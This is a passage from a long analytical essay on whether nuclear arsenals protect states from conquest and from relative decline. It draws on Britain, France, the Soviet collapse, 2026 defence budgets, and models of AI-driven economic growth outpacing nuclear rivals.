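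The weak point of the plan is its assumption that each seizure carries the same risk. Each one makes the defender more certain of what the attacker intends, which is why Jervis thinks even limited demands stiffen resistance. In the example, the attacker has to stop once the risk of taking the next part rises above one in 2,000, and it cannot tell beforehand when that will happen. Events may also slip out of leaders' control and lead to nuclear war without anyone deciding on it. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, called this the "threat that leaves something to chance". Jervis mentions that during the Cuban missile crisis an American spy plane strayed over the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy remarked that there is always someone "who doesn't get the word".

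West Berlin is an example of a defender keeping a very small territory. The city lay about 100 miles inside East Germany, and the Western allies could not have defended it with conventional forces. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened its status from 1958. According to Gavin, President de Gaulle of France accepted that the city mattered little materially but believed that a retreat would destroy confidence in American promises. The Soviet Union never took West Berlin. At Kargil, by contrast, India relied on infantry and artillery to recover its posts.

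Gradual encroachment therefore gives a nuclear state a reason to keep good conventional forces. Waltz accepts this for Israel, which he says must be ready to fight for the West Bank and Gaza because nuclear threats will not protect them. India, Pakistan and China, which claims Taiwan and much of the South China Sea, need such forces more than a state with undisputed borders does. These are also the forces that AI is most likely to improve, so a secure arsenal gives a state with many disputed claims less freedom to adopt AI slowly than it gives a state with few.

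### Whether conquest had become rare anyway

The political scientist John Mueller argues in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would probably have avoided another world war after 1945 even without nuclear weapons. Leaders remembered the Second World War, which had killed about 50 million people, and they expected any new conflict between major powers to grow into another world war. The United States and the Soviet Union were both fairly content with what they had won. Soviet leaders also preferred subversion and revolution to open war.

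Mueller thinks American industry would have deterred the Soviet Union even without the bomb. During the Second World War the United States had sent the Soviet Union supplies including 409,526 trucks, so Stalin knew how much American factories could produce. If he had overrun Western Europe, he would have been in Japan's position after Pearl Harbor, with large gains and no way to stop the United States from mobilising against him. Mueller compares nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and conventional world war to a jump from the 5th, since the first is more frightening but hardly anyone would choose either.

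Jervis agrees with Mueller that the gains from war had fallen and that Hitler was exceptionally willing to take risks. But he thinks Mueller understates the difference between conventional and nuclear war. Most Germans and Japanese survived the Second World War, many later prospered, and the Allies won. Conventional wars also sometimes bring quick victories, as they did for Germany in 1939–40 and Israel in 1967. Jervis argues that without nuclear weapons, each side would keep looking for a way to win quickly.

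This disagreement matters for AI because, in Mueller's account, the prospect of a long and ruinous war deters attackers, and an army that expected AI to help it win quickly would have less to fear. The threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter that army, unless AI also helped it find and destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons.

Norms are another explanation for the decline of conquest. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against the territory of other states, and Tanisha Fazal attributes much of the decline to a norm that the United States promoted. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition drove it out, although Kuwait had no nuclear weapons.

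The fact that no nuclear state has been conquered does little to show whether a secure second strike prevents conquest. The nine nuclear states have had the weapons for a combined total of roughly 500 years, counting from each country's first test, or from about 1967 for Israel. Suppose an ordinary state since 1945 has faced a yearly risk of conquest of one in 1,000, which is only a rough guess. Then even if nuclear weapons did nothing, there would be about a 60 per cent chance that none of the nine would have been conquered. The record would be strong evidence only if their yearly risk without the weapons had been around six in 1,000 or more, and the risk for the United States was surely far lower.

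Comparing the same rivals before and after they had nuclear weapons is more useful. In 1965 Indian troops crossed the international border towards Lahore, and in 1971 India's army helped split Pakistan in two. Since both countries tested weapons in 1998, India has struck targets inside Pakistan but has not sent an army across the border to take territory. This supports Waltz, though it is only one pair of countries, and outside mediation may explain part of the change.

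Iraq and Russia each annexed territory from a neighbour that had no nuclear weapons. A coalition fought Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons either, but no outside power sent its army to fight Russia on Ukraine's behalf. Russia's much larger conventional forces explain some of the caution. But President Biden said in 2022 that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would mean a third world war, which suggests that Russia's nuclear arsenal protected it from intervention even though it was the invader.

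d'Ambruoso makes a related point about the non-use of nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation and moral revulsion may each be enough to prevent it, so the historical record cannot easily show which one did. The same may be true of conquest, and the clearest test would come if the norm against it kept weakening, as Russia's annexations suggest it might. If the norm has been doing most of the work, nuclear states with stronger neighbours would begin to face invasions aimed at conquest too. If the weapons have, such invasions would fall almost entirely on states that have neither an arsenal nor a nuclear protector.

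## Britain and France: relative decline without conquest

Britain and France have lost most of the power they had before the Second World War, but both are still independent. They look like the best evidence that a nuclear state can fall behind its rivals and survive, though much of their decline came before they had nuclear weapons, and the United States has protected both since 1949.

### What each lost and kept

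In 1945 Britain had about 5 million people in its armed forces and ruled roughly 700 million people overseas. By 1965 it ruled about 5 million, most of them in Hong Kong. India became independent in 1947, five years before the first British nuclear test, and most of the African colonies became independent after the test, so having the weapons made no visible difference to decolonization. Britain now has about 140,000 regular troops, and fewer than 300,000 people live in its remaining overseas territories.

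France lost Indochina in 1954 and tested its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian desert in February 1960. Two years later Algeria became independent. About a million settlers of European descent lived in northern Algeria, which French law had treated as part of France, so by that law a nuclear state lost part of its homeland. It lost the land to an insurgency and to domestic weariness with the war, and neither offered a sensible target for nuclear retaliation. The French armed forces had about a million members during the Algerian War and have about 200,000 now.

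The economic decline was gentler. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain produced 6.5 per cent of world output in 1950 and 3.3 per cent in 1998. France's share rose from 4.1 per cent in 1950 to 4.3 per cent in 1973, during its long post-war boom, and then fell to 3.4 per cent by 1998. On recent International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates, each country produces a little over 2 per cent. Britain's economy more than tripled in size between 1950 and 1998, so, like the slower-growing state in the growth model above, it became richer while its share shrank.

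The Suez crisis of 1956 showed how little a nuclear arsenal helps against economic coercion. Four years after its first nuclear test, Britain joined France and Israel in attacking Egypt to regain control of the Suez Canal. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks, but Britain gave way mainly because of financial pressure from the United States. Investors were selling sterling, and the United States refused to let Britain borrow from the IMF to support the currency until it agreed to withdraw.

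Both countries also kept a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, with a veto. Their arsenals do not explain this, because they got the seats in 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and they can veto any change to the Charter that would take the seats away.

### How much damage is enough

Neither country could match the Soviet arsenal, so each had to decide how much damage it needed to threaten. British planners concluded that Britain must be able to destroy Moscow, the centre of Soviet state power, even when acting alone. Officials called this the Moscow criterion.

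The criterion became harder to meet when the Soviet Union built 64 nuclear-armed interceptors around Moscow. Britain's Polaris submarines, on patrol from 1968, had 16 missiles each, with three warheads per missile. If only one submarine was at sea, the defenders had four interceptors for every missile. The three warheads from each missile also fell close together, so one interceptor's explosion might destroy more than one of them.

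Britain responded with Chevaline, an upgrade that replaced the three warheads on each Polaris missile with two tougher ones and a small craft that released decoys. Successive governments hid the project from Parliament until January 1980, when the defence secretary, Francis Pym, disclosed that it would cost about £1 billion. The 1972 estimate was about £175 million, although high inflation accounts for much of the difference. Chevaline entered service in 1982, and Britain later replaced Polaris with the larger American Trident missile.

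Some people in the government doubted that Britain needed to threaten Moscow. Officials who studied the options in 1978 considered threatening Leningrad and several other cities outside the range of the Moscow interceptors. David Owen, then foreign secretary, argued that the prospect of a million Soviet deaths would be enough to deter an attack. Waltz similarly thought American estimates of unacceptable damage were absurdly high. If Owen was right, Britain paid for Chevaline to meet a stricter standard than deterrence required, but nobody could safely test whether the lower standard was enough.

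French strategists called their own approach the deterrence of the strong by the weak. Its best-known theorist was Pierre Gallois, an air force general who explained the idea to Charles de Gaulle in 1956, two years before de Gaulle returned to power. Gallois argued that the damage a country has to threaten depends on how much that country is worth to an attacker. If France was worth a tenth as much to the Soviet Union as the United States was, then threatening a tenth of the damage would protect it, provided retaliation was equally likely.

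De Gaulle put the point more brutally when he told a minister that France would soon be able to kill 80 million Russians, and that nobody lightly attacks a country that can do that, even if the attacker could kill every French person many times over.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that retaliation was equally likely. A French president who fired at Soviet cities could expect France to be destroyed in return, so the Soviet Union might have thought retaliation less likely from France than from the United States. In 1962 McNamara dismissed small independent nuclear forces as "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". The French replied that an attacker could never be sure France would not retaliate, which is also Waltz's argument. McNamara's point about obsolescence was sounder, as Chevaline showed.

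### The nuclear changes of 2026

The same problem helps explain why France is now enlarging its arsenal. On 2 March 2026 President Macron announced the first increase in French warheads since 1992. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) analyses the speech and lists the reasons he gave, including improvements in competitors' defences and the possibility that adversaries might act together. Russia and China have both strengthened their missile defences. An arsenal sized to do enough damage to one enemy may be too small if some of its warheads cannot get through, or if it has to threaten two enemies at once.

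Macron gave no number or date for the increase. The armed forces minister has suggested the new warheads could be ready by about 2030. Fayet notes that France could put more of them on each submarine missile or build more air-launched missiles, and it has not announced any extra submarines or aircraft to carry them. In the long run, France plans a new class of missile submarine for the later 2030s and a hypersonic missile for its aircraft.

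Macron also left out the familiar phrases "unacceptable damage" and "strict sufficiency", the principle that France keeps only the weapons it needs. According to CNEWS's *Nouvelles têtes nucléaires, sous-marins, missiles, partenariat européen* (2026), he said instead that no state, however powerful or vast, could escape a French strike or recover from it. He called this a "strategy of asymmetry", which restates Gallois's reasoning in new terms, and said that a single French submarine carries a thousand times the power of the first American atomic bomb.

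Macron named France's overseas territories among the vital interests its nuclear arsenal protects, which earlier presidential speeches had not done. Fayet connects this change with Chinese threats to territories such as New Caledonia and with the dispute over Denmark's sovereignty in Greenland. Such a declaration may not be enough to make a nuclear threat believable, since Argentina seized the Falklands even though Britain had nuclear weapons.

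Macron also offered eight European countries a closer part in French deterrence, but France alone would still decide whether to fire. The phrase "Gaullist policy, updated", from Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026), therefore fits the speech.

British policy changed less. The UK government's *Defence Investment Plan* (2026) confirms four new missile submarines, which will enter service from the early 2030s, and a new warhead called Astraea. It also says work on the submarines' successors will start in this Parliament. The main addition is the purchase of 12 F-35A aircraft, which will let Britain join the NATO mission in which allied aircraft can carry American nuclear bombs. The Royal Air Force, which gave up its own nuclear bombs in 1998, will regain a nuclear role, but only with American weapons and consent.

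### What the arsenals cost the other forces

The British government expects to spend about 20 to 25 per cent of the defence budget on nuclear work over the next few years. It plans to spend £63.6 billion in the four years to 2029/30, almost as much as the £65 billion planned for land, air and maritime equipment combined. The nuclear figure overstates the cost of deterrence, because it includes attack submarines that run on nuclear reactors but carry conventional weapons. All of these figures exclude most staff costs.

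Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary-general who led the government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025, supports an independent deterrent. But at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Defence Investment Plan* (2026), he said that its expense "crowds out a lot of the other ambitions" the country might have and squeezes conventional defence. Describing the result, his fellow reviewer General Sir Richard Barrons said that Britain ranked 31st of 32 NATO members against its capability targets, ahead only of Iceland, which has no armed forces. He also said that the corps NATO most wants from Britain currently consists of about two brigades.

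France spends a smaller share of its defence budget on nuclear deterrence. Boursorama's *Dissuasion nucléaire française* (2026) reports that the armed forces minister put it at 13 per cent of the €57.1 billion budget for 2026, which would be about €7.4 billion. Fayet estimates €6–7 billion, while *Le gouvernement veut injecter €36 mds de plus dans la défense*, by the Reuters journalist John Irish, gives €5.6 billion a year for maintaining the existing weapons. Because the whole budget is growing, the government intends to keep the share at about 13 per cent even as it builds more warheads. Parliament's update to the military spending law, which took effect in August 2026, added €36 billion for 2026–2030. Xinhua's *France publishes updated military programming law for 2024-2030* (2026) puts the new total for 2024–2030 at €436 billion.

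Most of the recent growth in French defence spending has gone to things other than nuclear deterrence. According to the French Senate, the 2026 defence budget rose by €6.67 billion, of which deterrence got €487 million and major conventional equipment €3.36 billion. France still has serious conventional gaps. Fayet points out that it is not yet developing a long-range conventional missile for its ground forces, because the state has not chosen between two rival designs. The government hopes to have a conventional ballistic missile with a range of about 2,500 kilometres by 2035.

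Both countries have repeatedly cut conventional forces while protecting their nuclear programmes. Britain's 1957 defence white paper is the clearest case. The defence minister, Duncan Sandys, ended conscription, planned to cut the forces from about 690,000 people to 375,000 by 1962, and justified the change partly by Britain's growing nuclear power. In 1981 the defence minister, John Nott, planned to shrink the surface fleet and sell the aircraft carrier *Invincible*, while keeping the commitment to buy Trident. Argentina invaded the Falklands the next year, before the sale went through, and *Invincible* sailed with the task force.

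French governments made a similar choice in the 1960s, when nuclear weapons took around half of military equipment spending by common estimates. The effect on France's conventional forces became clear in the Gulf War of 1991. France sent fewer than 20,000 people, compared with about 50,000 from Britain, and depended on American satellites for much of its intelligence. It relied on conscripts for much of its army and would not send them to the Gulf. Within a few years it had set up a new military intelligence directorate and decided to end conscription.

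Nuclear weapons probably slowed conventional modernisation in both countries, but this may have been more because money ran short than because leaders felt secure. A government that feels safe chooses to spend less on tanks and ships, whereas one that has to pay for nuclear submarines may still want tanks and ships but be unable to afford them. Sandys gives some support to the first explanation and Robertson to the second. Only the first supports the nuclear reply, which depends on leaders feeling less pressure to keep up.

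Sandys's 1957 policy of replacing soldiers with nuclear weapons also casts doubt on the hope that nuclear security will keep people in military jobs. A government that trusts its nuclear arsenal may employ fewer people in its armed forces, whether or not it buys much new conventional technology.

### Military AI in both countries

Neither government presents its arsenal as a reason to adopt military AI slowly. In the Defence Investment Plan, British ministers endorse the Strategic Defence Review's claim that whoever gets new technology to troops fastest will win. They call investment in AI "a strategic necessity to outpace adversaries", which resembles the general argument that rivalry forces states to delegate.

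The British programme centres on the Digital Targeting Web, a network that will link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. Barrons told the committee that AI would manage the incoming data under human supervision. "Without AI, you cannot manage it," he said. The system would also rank targets and assign them to weapons, he told the committee. In this form of delegation, software prepares the choices and a person approves them. The army is also moving towards a force made up of 20 per cent crewed equipment, 40 per cent machines cheap enough to risk losing, and 40 per cent single-use munitions.

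The sums are still modest. The plan contains four specific AI projects for the next four years:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, which will develop swarms of uncrewed systems, automated planning and faster intelligence analysis;
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER and related work, which supplies AI tools to support decisions across the ministry;
- £80 million for AI to help army commanders make decisions;
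- £20 million for AI to process data from underwater surveillance.

Together they come to £300 million, or about 0.1 per cent of planned defence spending. The nuclear programme will cost more than 200 times as much. This comparison understates spending on AI, because the government is also spending £1.8 billion on the targeting web and over £5 billion on autonomous systems, many of which will use AI. AI software also costs far less than submarines, so a small budget does not necessarily mean slow adoption.

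The government plans to spend at least £17 billion on the targeting web and its supporting networks between 2030 and 2035, against £7.5 billion before then. Mike Martin, an MP on the committee, objected that the later money is still unfunded. Barrons wanted the government to move faster, since Russia rather than Britain will decide when Britain has to be ready. He thinks Britain must modernise before an attack that may never come, which is an example of anticipation putting pressure on a nuclear state. The Defence Secretary, Dan Jarvis, gave a partial reply in the UK government's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*. He said that it would be reckless to ignore the lessons of Ukraine, but that Britain differs from Ukraine because it is "a member of NATO and a nuclear power". No minister comes closer to arguing that nuclear weapons reduce the need to modernise, and Jarvis was presenting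 a large increase in spending on drones and AI at the time.

France created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in 2024 to build AI tools for its armed forces. The defence ministry planned to spend about €2 billion on military AI between 2024 and 2030, and said it aimed to make France first in Europe and third in the world in the field. The ministry has bought a classified supercomputer to train models on secret data without depending on foreign companies, and has signed an agreement to use models from Mistral, a French AI company.

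French policy limits the delegation of lethal decisions to machines. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, said in 2019 that France would not let a machine decide on its own whether someone lives or dies. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted, under conditions, weapons that perform some lethal functions autonomously within limits set by a commander. Parly and the committee justified the limit by appealing to ethics, law and the need for commanders to keep control, and neither argued that nuclear weapons allowed France to accept it.

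### Germany, Italy and Japan

Germany, Italy and Japan show what happened to comparable states that had no nuclear weapons of their own. The output figures are Maddison's, and those for Germany cover both East and West Germany.

| State | Share of world output, 1950 | Share of world output, 1998 | Own nuclear weapons | American defence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6.5% | 3.3% | since 1952 | signed 1949 |
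| France | 4.1% | 3.4% | since 1960 | signed 1949 |
| Germany | 5.0% | 4.3% | none | 1955 (West Germany) |
| Italy | 3.1% | 3.0% | none | signed 1949 |
| Japan | 3.0% | 7.7% | none | signed 1951 |

Germany, Japan and Italy all lost the Second World War. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan and took away their overseas possessions, and Germany lost about a quarter of its pre-war territory in Europe and remained divided until 1990. No foreign state has conquered any of the three since the war. Japan more than doubled its share of world output, Italy's barely changed, and Germany's fell proportionally less than Britain's. A nuclear arsenal was not necessary for survival or economic success.

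Conventional forces also show no clear difference between Britain and France, which have nuclear weapons, and Germany, which does not. West Germany had nearly half a million troops in the 1980s. After the Cold War, Germany cut that number to fewer than 200,000 and let much of its equipment decay, although it had no nuclear programme to pay for. British and French critics attribute similar neglect in their own countries to the cost of nuclear weapons. Low expectations of war after 1990 probably explain much of it in all three countries.

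The United States promised to defend all five countries and kept troops in Europe and Japan throughout the Cold War, so the comparison does not show that nuclear weapons in general were unnecessary. Britain and France may have survived because of their own weapons, because of the American guarantee, or because the Soviet Union never intended to invade, as Mueller argues. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, since all five countries survived under the same protector. Finland, Austria and Sweden give Mueller some support because they survived the Cold War with neither nuclear weapons nor an American defense treaty, but the Soviet Union may have left them alone partly because attacking them risked a wider war.

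Britain's arsenal also depends on the United States. Britain buys its Trident missiles under a 1963 agreement, and the two countries have shared nuclear weapons technology under a separate agreement since 1958. But Britain makes its own warheads, and only the prime minister can order their use. Robertson told the committee that "the Americans provide the real, big nuclear umbrella" and that Britain adds to it.

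France offers a somewhat better test. De Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's military command in 1966 and made American troops leave the country. If the French arsenal had been a poor substitute for American protection, this should have been dangerous. But France stayed in the alliance, and any Soviet army would have had to cross West Germany, where more than 200,000 American troops remained. The arsenal gave France the freedom to disagree with the United States, but the case doesn't show what would have happened if American protection had ended.

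That possibility became less remote when President Trump threatened in April 2026 to take the United States out of NATO. Irish lists uncertainty about American commitments among the reasons France is spending more on defence. France plans to spend €76.3 billion on defence in 2030, nearly double the 2017 figure, and will put an extra €8.5 billion into munitions. If its own nuclear arsenal had been enough to make France feel safe, doubts about American protection should have had little effect on its conventional budget. Some of the money is for defending other Europeans, whose safety French leaders regard as part of their own.

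## Losing position without conquest: the Soviet collapse and AI-driven growth

The Soviet Union fell much further than Britain or France. In December 1991 it broke up into fifteen states, although it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and no foreign army was attacking it. This elimination followed years of decline relative to a richer rival. Some writers on AI treat it as a preview of what will happen to nuclear states whose economies fall far behind.

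### Ogarkov's warnings

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, warned that electronics would bring the next great change in warfare. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, he said that new precision weapons and automated targeting systems could make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive, bringing them close to nuclear weapons in effect. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, the American journalist Leslie Gelb reported that Ogarkov had told him privately that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern weapons without an economic revolution, and had wondered whether it could have one without a political revolution.

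In the same 1984 interview, Ogarkov said that neither superpower could disarm the other any longer, because a few surviving warheads would be enough for a devastating reply. He believed the Soviet second strike was secure and still wanted rapid modernisation, which is some evidence against the claim that nuclear security relieves the pressure to adopt new technology. But he was a general arguing for his own forces. The politicians who funded them had been restraining military spending, and they dismissed him in September 1984, probably in part because he kept asking for more.

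*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth 2000) reports that the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers in 1987, while the United States produced 8,668,000, about 170 times as many. General Gareev, a former deputy chief of staff, recalled that officers wanted a crash programme in microelectronics, modelled on the one that had produced Soviet nuclear weapons. But the last great effort of that kind, to build thermonuclear weapons and missiles, took place in the 1950s, when the Soviet economy was growing fastest relative to its rivals. By the 1980s the economy could not easily support another.

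Western companies were also sharing the cost of new technology with one another. By one count, agreements between firms in information technology and biotechnology rose from an average of 6.5 a year in the early 1970s to 271 a year in 1984–87. Almost all of these alliances joined firms in Western Europe, Japan and North America, while Soviet engineers had to develop most technology alone.

### Economic pressure and nuclear security

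Brooks and Wohlforth use this record to explain why the Soviet Union gave up so much of its international position in the late 1980s. Soviet output peaked in 1970 at 57 per cent of American output, by a CIA estimate that even the agency's economists thought too high. In the decade before Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. A smaller gap, 0.8 points behind Germany, had alarmed the British elite before the First World War. The Soviet Union was also spending 15 to 20 per cent of its output on defence, at least four times the American share, and subsidising its allies in Eastern Europe. In October 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that his country would lose another round of the arms race, because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities".

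The order of events supports their explanation. Gorbachev began by raising military spending and escalating the war in Afghanistan, hoping that faster growth would pay for both. Growth did not recover, and the budget deficit rose from 2.4 per cent of output in 1986 to 8.8 per cent in 1988. It was only then that he announced a unilateral cut of half a million Soviet troops and came to rely on the most radical reformers among his advisers.

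In a 1995 chapter on what he called the nuclear peace, the political scientist Kenneth Oye examined why Gorbachev felt able to retrench. The Soviet Union had wanted a belt of friendly states in Eastern Europe largely because Germany had invaded through that region in 1941. Oye argued that nuclear deterrence had made another invasion so unlikely that Soviet leaders could let those states go and experiment with reform at home without fearing for the country's survival.

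The nuclear and economic explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that nuclear weapons gave Soviet leaders "a margin of safety" that made retrenchment easier to accept, but they deny that the weapons created the wish to retrench, since little about them changed in the 1980s. That seems right, and it makes economic pressure the better explanation for the timing of the change. Nuclear security probably does more to explain why Soviet leaders accepted such large losses without a fight. It was not strictly necessary for retrenchment, since Britain also retrenched as it declined around 1900, though Britain had the protection of the sea and the world's largest navy.

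Neither explanation accounts for the break-up itself, and Brooks and Wohlforth do not claim that theirs does. According to *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018), the collapse amazed people at the time, partly because it was so quick and peaceful. Suri's *Explaining the End of the Cold War* gives leaders as much prominence as economic and social forces. Gorbachev's decisions mattered a great deal. He allowed competitive elections, which brought nationalists to power in several Soviet republics, and a failed coup in August 1991 destroyed the central government's remaining authority. North Korea's economy did much worse in the 1990s than the Soviet economy had, and famine killed hundreds of thousands of people, but its government allowed no such opening and survived.

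The Soviet Union is also a poor model of a state that trusts its deterrent and modernises slowly, because it exhausted itself trying to keep up. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, by contrast, announced a cut of a million soldiers in 1985, and his government ranked defence last among its four priorities for modernisation. China's arsenal was small and its conventional forces fell further behind, but its economy grew so fast that it later became the main rival of the United States. Deng justified the cuts by saying that a major war was unlikely, and he did not credit China's nuclear weapons for that. Still, his policy shows that a nuclear state can neglect military technology for a decade or more and come out stronger, provided its economy grows.

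### The claim that arsenals only buy time

AI could change whether that condition holds. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons will protect a state only until a much more advanced rival finds a way round them. During the Cold War, new weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to protect its second strike before the other could exploit a weakness. If the United States had built accurate long-range missiles by the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. AI that automated military research could create technological gaps that large.

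A nuclear arsenal would still make an early attack too risky, and the defender could use the delay to hide its forces better or build new ones. According to the essay, China could do this because it has its own AI industry, but Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI. In the essay's scenario, the United States and China cover their land with factories that build more factories, while Russia's income and conventional forces lose their value until nuclear weapons are its only remaining influence. The richer states then need only wait for Russia to collapse as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear states could become vassals in the same way, and the essay predicts that they would be easier to subdue.

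A leader in AI might also speed up the process with many small, deniable attacks on a rival's industry. The author accepts that the leader could misjudge how far it can go, as could an invader seizing territory piece by piece.

Russia's experience after 1991 is a better test of the argument than the Soviet collapse. Russia's output fell by about 40 per cent during the 1990s, and its army lost a war against separatists in Chechnya, a region of about a million people. It could not stop NATO from admitting Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Russia lost influence, but no foreign state invaded it or dictated its government, and within a decade of the low point it was again using force against its neighbours. A possible reply is that an economy a few per cent the size of its rival's is in a different position from one that has shrunk by 40 per cent, so it matters how large the gap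 could become.

### How one economy could outgrow the others

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how countries could lose position through AI-driven growth elsewhere. Davidson describes the work as speculative. Over the last few generations, countries have tended to double their output about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's remains eight times the size.

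Davidson argues that the ratio would change if AI and robots could do all human work. An economy could then use its output to make more workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise as it got larger. He uses the equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Here Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. If one country starts out twice as large as another, then by the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by only about 82 per cent, and the lead has widened to 11 to 1. The equation cannot hold for long, because it soon gives an infinitely large economy, but it shows how a modest lead could widen without any attack.

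Trade weakens the result, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar gain would take the American share to about 70 per cent. (This works if the eightfold gain applies to the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, which would rise from 25:75 to 200:75.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

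Davidson's most serious doubt is about copying, because a leader has to invent technology that its rivals can then buy, steal or reverse-engineer. His example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which built on training techniques that American companies had developed. American AI firms would also want to sell their services abroad, and most of the world's factories and factory workers are outside the United States, so much of the new machinery would probably be built in places like Germany. He concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian states behind. This would be a way to defeat Russia and China, which both have nuclear weapons, without going to war.

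A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks Davidson overestimates how easily other countries could copy a leader's technology. The commenter argues that if AI systems did the research, few people would know the secrets and be able to leak them. Industrial history also gives some reason to doubt that technology spreads by itself. Income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth now, according to an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Japan and China have shown that countries can catch up quickly, but it took organised effort.

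### How fast an automated economy might grow

Estimates of the speed of AI-driven growth vary enormously. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could expand if machines did all the work. It finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The calculation assumes no new inventions. Growth would be faster than today's only because an economy that can build its own workers can reinvest most of what it makes, whereas Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they make.

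The robots themselves would not be a large cost. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour. Such a robot would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Growth would start more slowly because few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools needed to make them are scarce. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that robot production now doubles about every three years. It also finds that a shortage of reducers, which are high-precision gearing parts, caps humanoid robot output at around 500,000 a year, about 30 times current production. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond.

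Binder calculates how fast a fully automated economy would grow, but nobody knows when or whether full automation will happen. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson defined explosive growth as world growth of more than 30 per cent a year and judged it plausible by 2100 but far from certain, since nothing like it has ever happened. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson also acknowledges in the later essay.

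### Two economies after ten years

Suppose two countries have economies of equal size. One automates and doubles its output every 2 years, which is growth of about 41 per cent a year. The other doubles every 20 years, or about 3.5 per cent a year, which would count as a good performance for a rich country today. After ten years:

- the fast economy has doubled five times and is 2⁵ = 32 times its original size;
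- the slow economy has been through half a doubling and is 2^0.5 = 1.41 times its original size;
- the ratio between them is 32 / 1.41, or about 23 to 1.

The slow country is 41 per cent richer than when it started, but its share of the two countries' combined output has fallen from 50 per cent to about 4. The ratio of the fast country's output to the slow country's doubles roughly every 27 months, and in the ninth year it passes the present ratio between the United States and Russia. With the milder growth rates used in the earlier model, the slow country still had 24 per cent of the total after three decades.

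The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show:

| What happens | Ratio after 10 years | Slow country's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 2 years against every 20 | 23 to 1 | 4% |
| Slow country copies its rival after 5 years and then keeps pace | 4.8 to 1 | 17% |
| Slow country copies its rival after 3 years and then keeps pace | 2.5 to 1 | 28% |
| Fast country doubles only every 5 years | 2.8 to 1 | 26% |

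To reach 23 to 1, the fast country would have to automate both physical and office work early enough for its economy to double five times in the decade. It would have to find the energy, minerals and parts for an economy 32 times as large. The slow country would have to go without the same machines for all ten years, either because it refused them or because its rival blocked its access to them. It would also have to gain little from trading with a rival that could make almost anything cheaply. And no other state could stop the expansion by sabotage or war, a possibility Davidson deliberately sets aside.

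The argument is weakest in assuming that a rival would not copy the leader. A government that watched its rival's economy grow fourfold in four years would have a very strong reason to change course, and after that the relative gap would stop widening. But the gap might not close, because a latecomer growing at the same rate stays behind. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

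In Binder's calculation, this kind of growth comes from construction, machining and assembly, and whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters does not affect the growth rate. A state could in principle automate its factories and keep people in its courts, ministries and military commands without falling far behind, as long as those people did not slow construction or manufacturing. That is a much easier choice than the one in the usual argument about rivalry, where a state has to hand over its government along with its industry.

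A state would find it harder to spend the gains on its people. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months instead of every 12. After five years it would have doubled three times, while a rival that reinvested nearly everything would have doubled five times and be four times larger if they started at the same size. Binder expects countries to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive. A secure arsenal might weaken that motive, because a state that did not fear invasion could accept being four times smaller in order to feed its citizens better.

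### What wealth can buy from a nuclear state

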